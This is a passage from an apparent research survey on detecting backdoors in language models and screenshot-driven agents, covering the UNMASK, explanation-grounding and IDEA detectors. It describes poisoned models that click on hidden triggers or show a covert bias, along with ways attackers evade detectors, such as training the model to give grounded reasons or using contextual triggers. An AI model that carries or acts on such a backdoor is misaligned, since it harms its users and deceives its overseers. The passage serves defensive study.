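If the context raises a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.6, the second factor is about 0.002, so even a very influential word gets a low score. If the context lowers the probability from 0.004 to 0.001, the factor is 0.8. A prompt's score is the highest score among its tokens, and the defender uses clean prompts to set the threshold.

Both factors are necessary. An important word in a question without a trigger also controls the answer, and in one setting influence alone had an AUROC of 0.503. Together, the two factors detected 99.3% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 5%, averaged over tests on 40 poisoned models. The best of seven detectors adapted from other systems detected 54.8%. UNMASK also identifies the suspicious token, and Wang and colleagues used this to retrain the models to ignore it, which reduced the average attack success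 rate from 95% to 1%.

An attacker can try to keep a trigger's influence small during poisoning. In one setup, this reduced the trace the trigger left, but it also lowered the attack success rate from 82% to 6%. When the trigger was an ordinary word at the start of the prompt ("please", "given" or "function"), UNMASK detected every triggered prompt. Triggers of several tokens were somewhat harder to detect, but the AUROC was at least 0.949 in all 16 settings.

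UNMASK assumes that the trigger is a short insertion with little connection to the surrounding text. In a software engineer's biography, by contrast, the words all fit together, and if several reveal the profession, blanking out one may change nothing. UNMASK also requires full access to the model.

A defender who can only query a model might ask it to explain its output. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, ask a text classifier for a label and a short reason, then measure how much of the reason has a basis in the input. The simplest measure is the share of content words in the reason that also occur in the input. If a poisoned model labels a positive film review negative, its reason may cite a dull plot that the review never mentions.

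The detector was tested on two seven-billion-parameter models with five datasets and four attacks, using 256 clean examples to set the thresholds. Its AUROC was higher than that of every other detector compared. The attackers in these tests controlled only the label. An attacker who also trains the model to give well-grounded reasons can evade the detector, and a more elaborate version that checks quoted evidence recovered only part of the lost detection performance.

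### Screens that overrule the instruction

Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots. Given the instruction "open the settings", a normal agent finds the settings button and clicks it. If the agent has a visual backdoor, an icon or pattern on the screen makes it click somewhere else. IDEA, the detector by Kou and colleagues discussed earlier, tests whether the instruction still determines the agent's action.

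It replaces the instruction with up to four others, each naming a different element on the screen, and measures how far the agent's internal state moves. It also blurs up to four regions of the screenshot, one at a time. If the agent is working normally, a new instruction should have a large effect and blurring an unrelated region should have little.

Both effects tend to be larger on unusual screens, so IDEA compares them with clean steps that are equally unusual. Let $u$ be the amount by which the strongest region's effect exceeds the expected value, and $v$ the amount by which the instruction's effect falls short of it. The score is

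$$\rho = \sqrt{\max(u,0)^2 + \max(v,0)^2}.$$

This formula prevents normal behaviour on one measure from cancelling abnormal behaviour on the other. In one triggered step, for example, the agent still responded well to new instructions ($v = -1.73$), but one region had far too much effect ($u = 5.00$). The formula gives a score of 5.00, whereas a plain sum would give 3.27.

IDEA runs this audit only if the agent's internal state is among roughly the 5% most unusual by Mahalanobis distance. Between 98% and 100% of triggered steps met that condition, so these triggers produced at least mildly unusual internal states. The table shows the share of triggered steps caught at a target false positive rate of 1%, counting only steps in which the agent obeyed the trigger.

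| Trigger | IDEA | Distance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Icon in a corner, which causes a click at a fixed place | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Pop-up banner, which the agent clicks | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Icon in a random place, which the agent clicks | 96.2% | 53.2% |
| Faint pattern over the whole screen | 89.8% | 89.1% |
| Icon that makes the agent type a text | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The actual false positive rate was 0.6% to 0.8%. At 0.7%, a 50-step task would still have about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms were independent. At a stricter false positive target of 0.5%, IDEA caught only 56.9% of the steps with the faint pattern, fewer than distance alone caught. The defender needs the model's weights and roughly 400 clean steps for calibration.

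Kou and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for these five triggers, all on one model, so they also tested it on two new poisoned models. It caught 97.5% of triggered steps on one and 88.3% on the other. On each model, one simpler score did better than the formula, but that score did badly on the other model.

An attacker can also manipulate an agent without a backdoor by placing a pop-up on a web page while the agent is using it. This attack happens only at inference time, and Kou and colleagues note that clean agents sometimes obey such pop-ups. IDEA can't determine whether an attack used a backdoor. When they showed one poisoned agent an icon from another agent's backdoor, it clicked inside that overlay in 89.9% of steps, and IDEA flagged 89.6% of steps. When agents ignored an overlay, the alarm rate mostly stayed near normal. An alarm is therefore evidence that something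 on the screen has taken control of the agent, and an operator would probably want to stop the click whether or not there is a backdoor.

### Triggers missing from the training data

A poisoned model has normally been trained on its trigger, which is the main reason it can treat a triggered input as ordinary. "Inductive backdoors", which Betley and colleagues introduced in December 2025, challenge this explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues describe them as broad associations that generalise beyond the triggers used in training.

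In one reproduced example, the training data paired the year 2027 with content about Israel, and the years 2024 to 2026 with dishes from random other countries. When asked for the best intelligence agency in the world in a prompt with a 2027 date, the model favoured Mossad. This is a weaker test of the explanation than the definition suggests, because the year 2027 was in the training data and only the subject of the question was new.

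In this backdoor, the features that several other backdoors shared neither responded strongly nor controlled the behaviour. Only two features did both consistently, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. A detector that has learned what backdoors have in common could easily miss one that consists of a bias about a single subject.

The more direct evidence on unseen triggers is mixed. In image models, Feng and colleagues found that new triggers worked if the network represented them much like the original. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested a language model trained to respond to a citation of one section of an internet standard. The hypothesis was that any technical authority with a section number would work, but in tests with 42 phrases, including citations of other standards, the backdoor generalised more narrowly.

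Training can also create triggers unintentionally. Inoculation prompting trains a model with prompts that request an unwanted behaviour, so that the model won't show it when the request is absent. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that this method can create "surprising backdoors", in which certain system prompts (the model's standing instructions) bring the behaviour back.

A model can respond to a contextual trigger without having seen that exact input in training, as long as training taught it an association that covers the input. For example, a backdoor that responds to software engineers has to work on biographies the model hasn't seen. A defender who searches the training data for a suspicious phrase may therefore find nothing, even with the complete dataset. If the trigger is the year 2027, the input won't look suspicious either once that year arrives.
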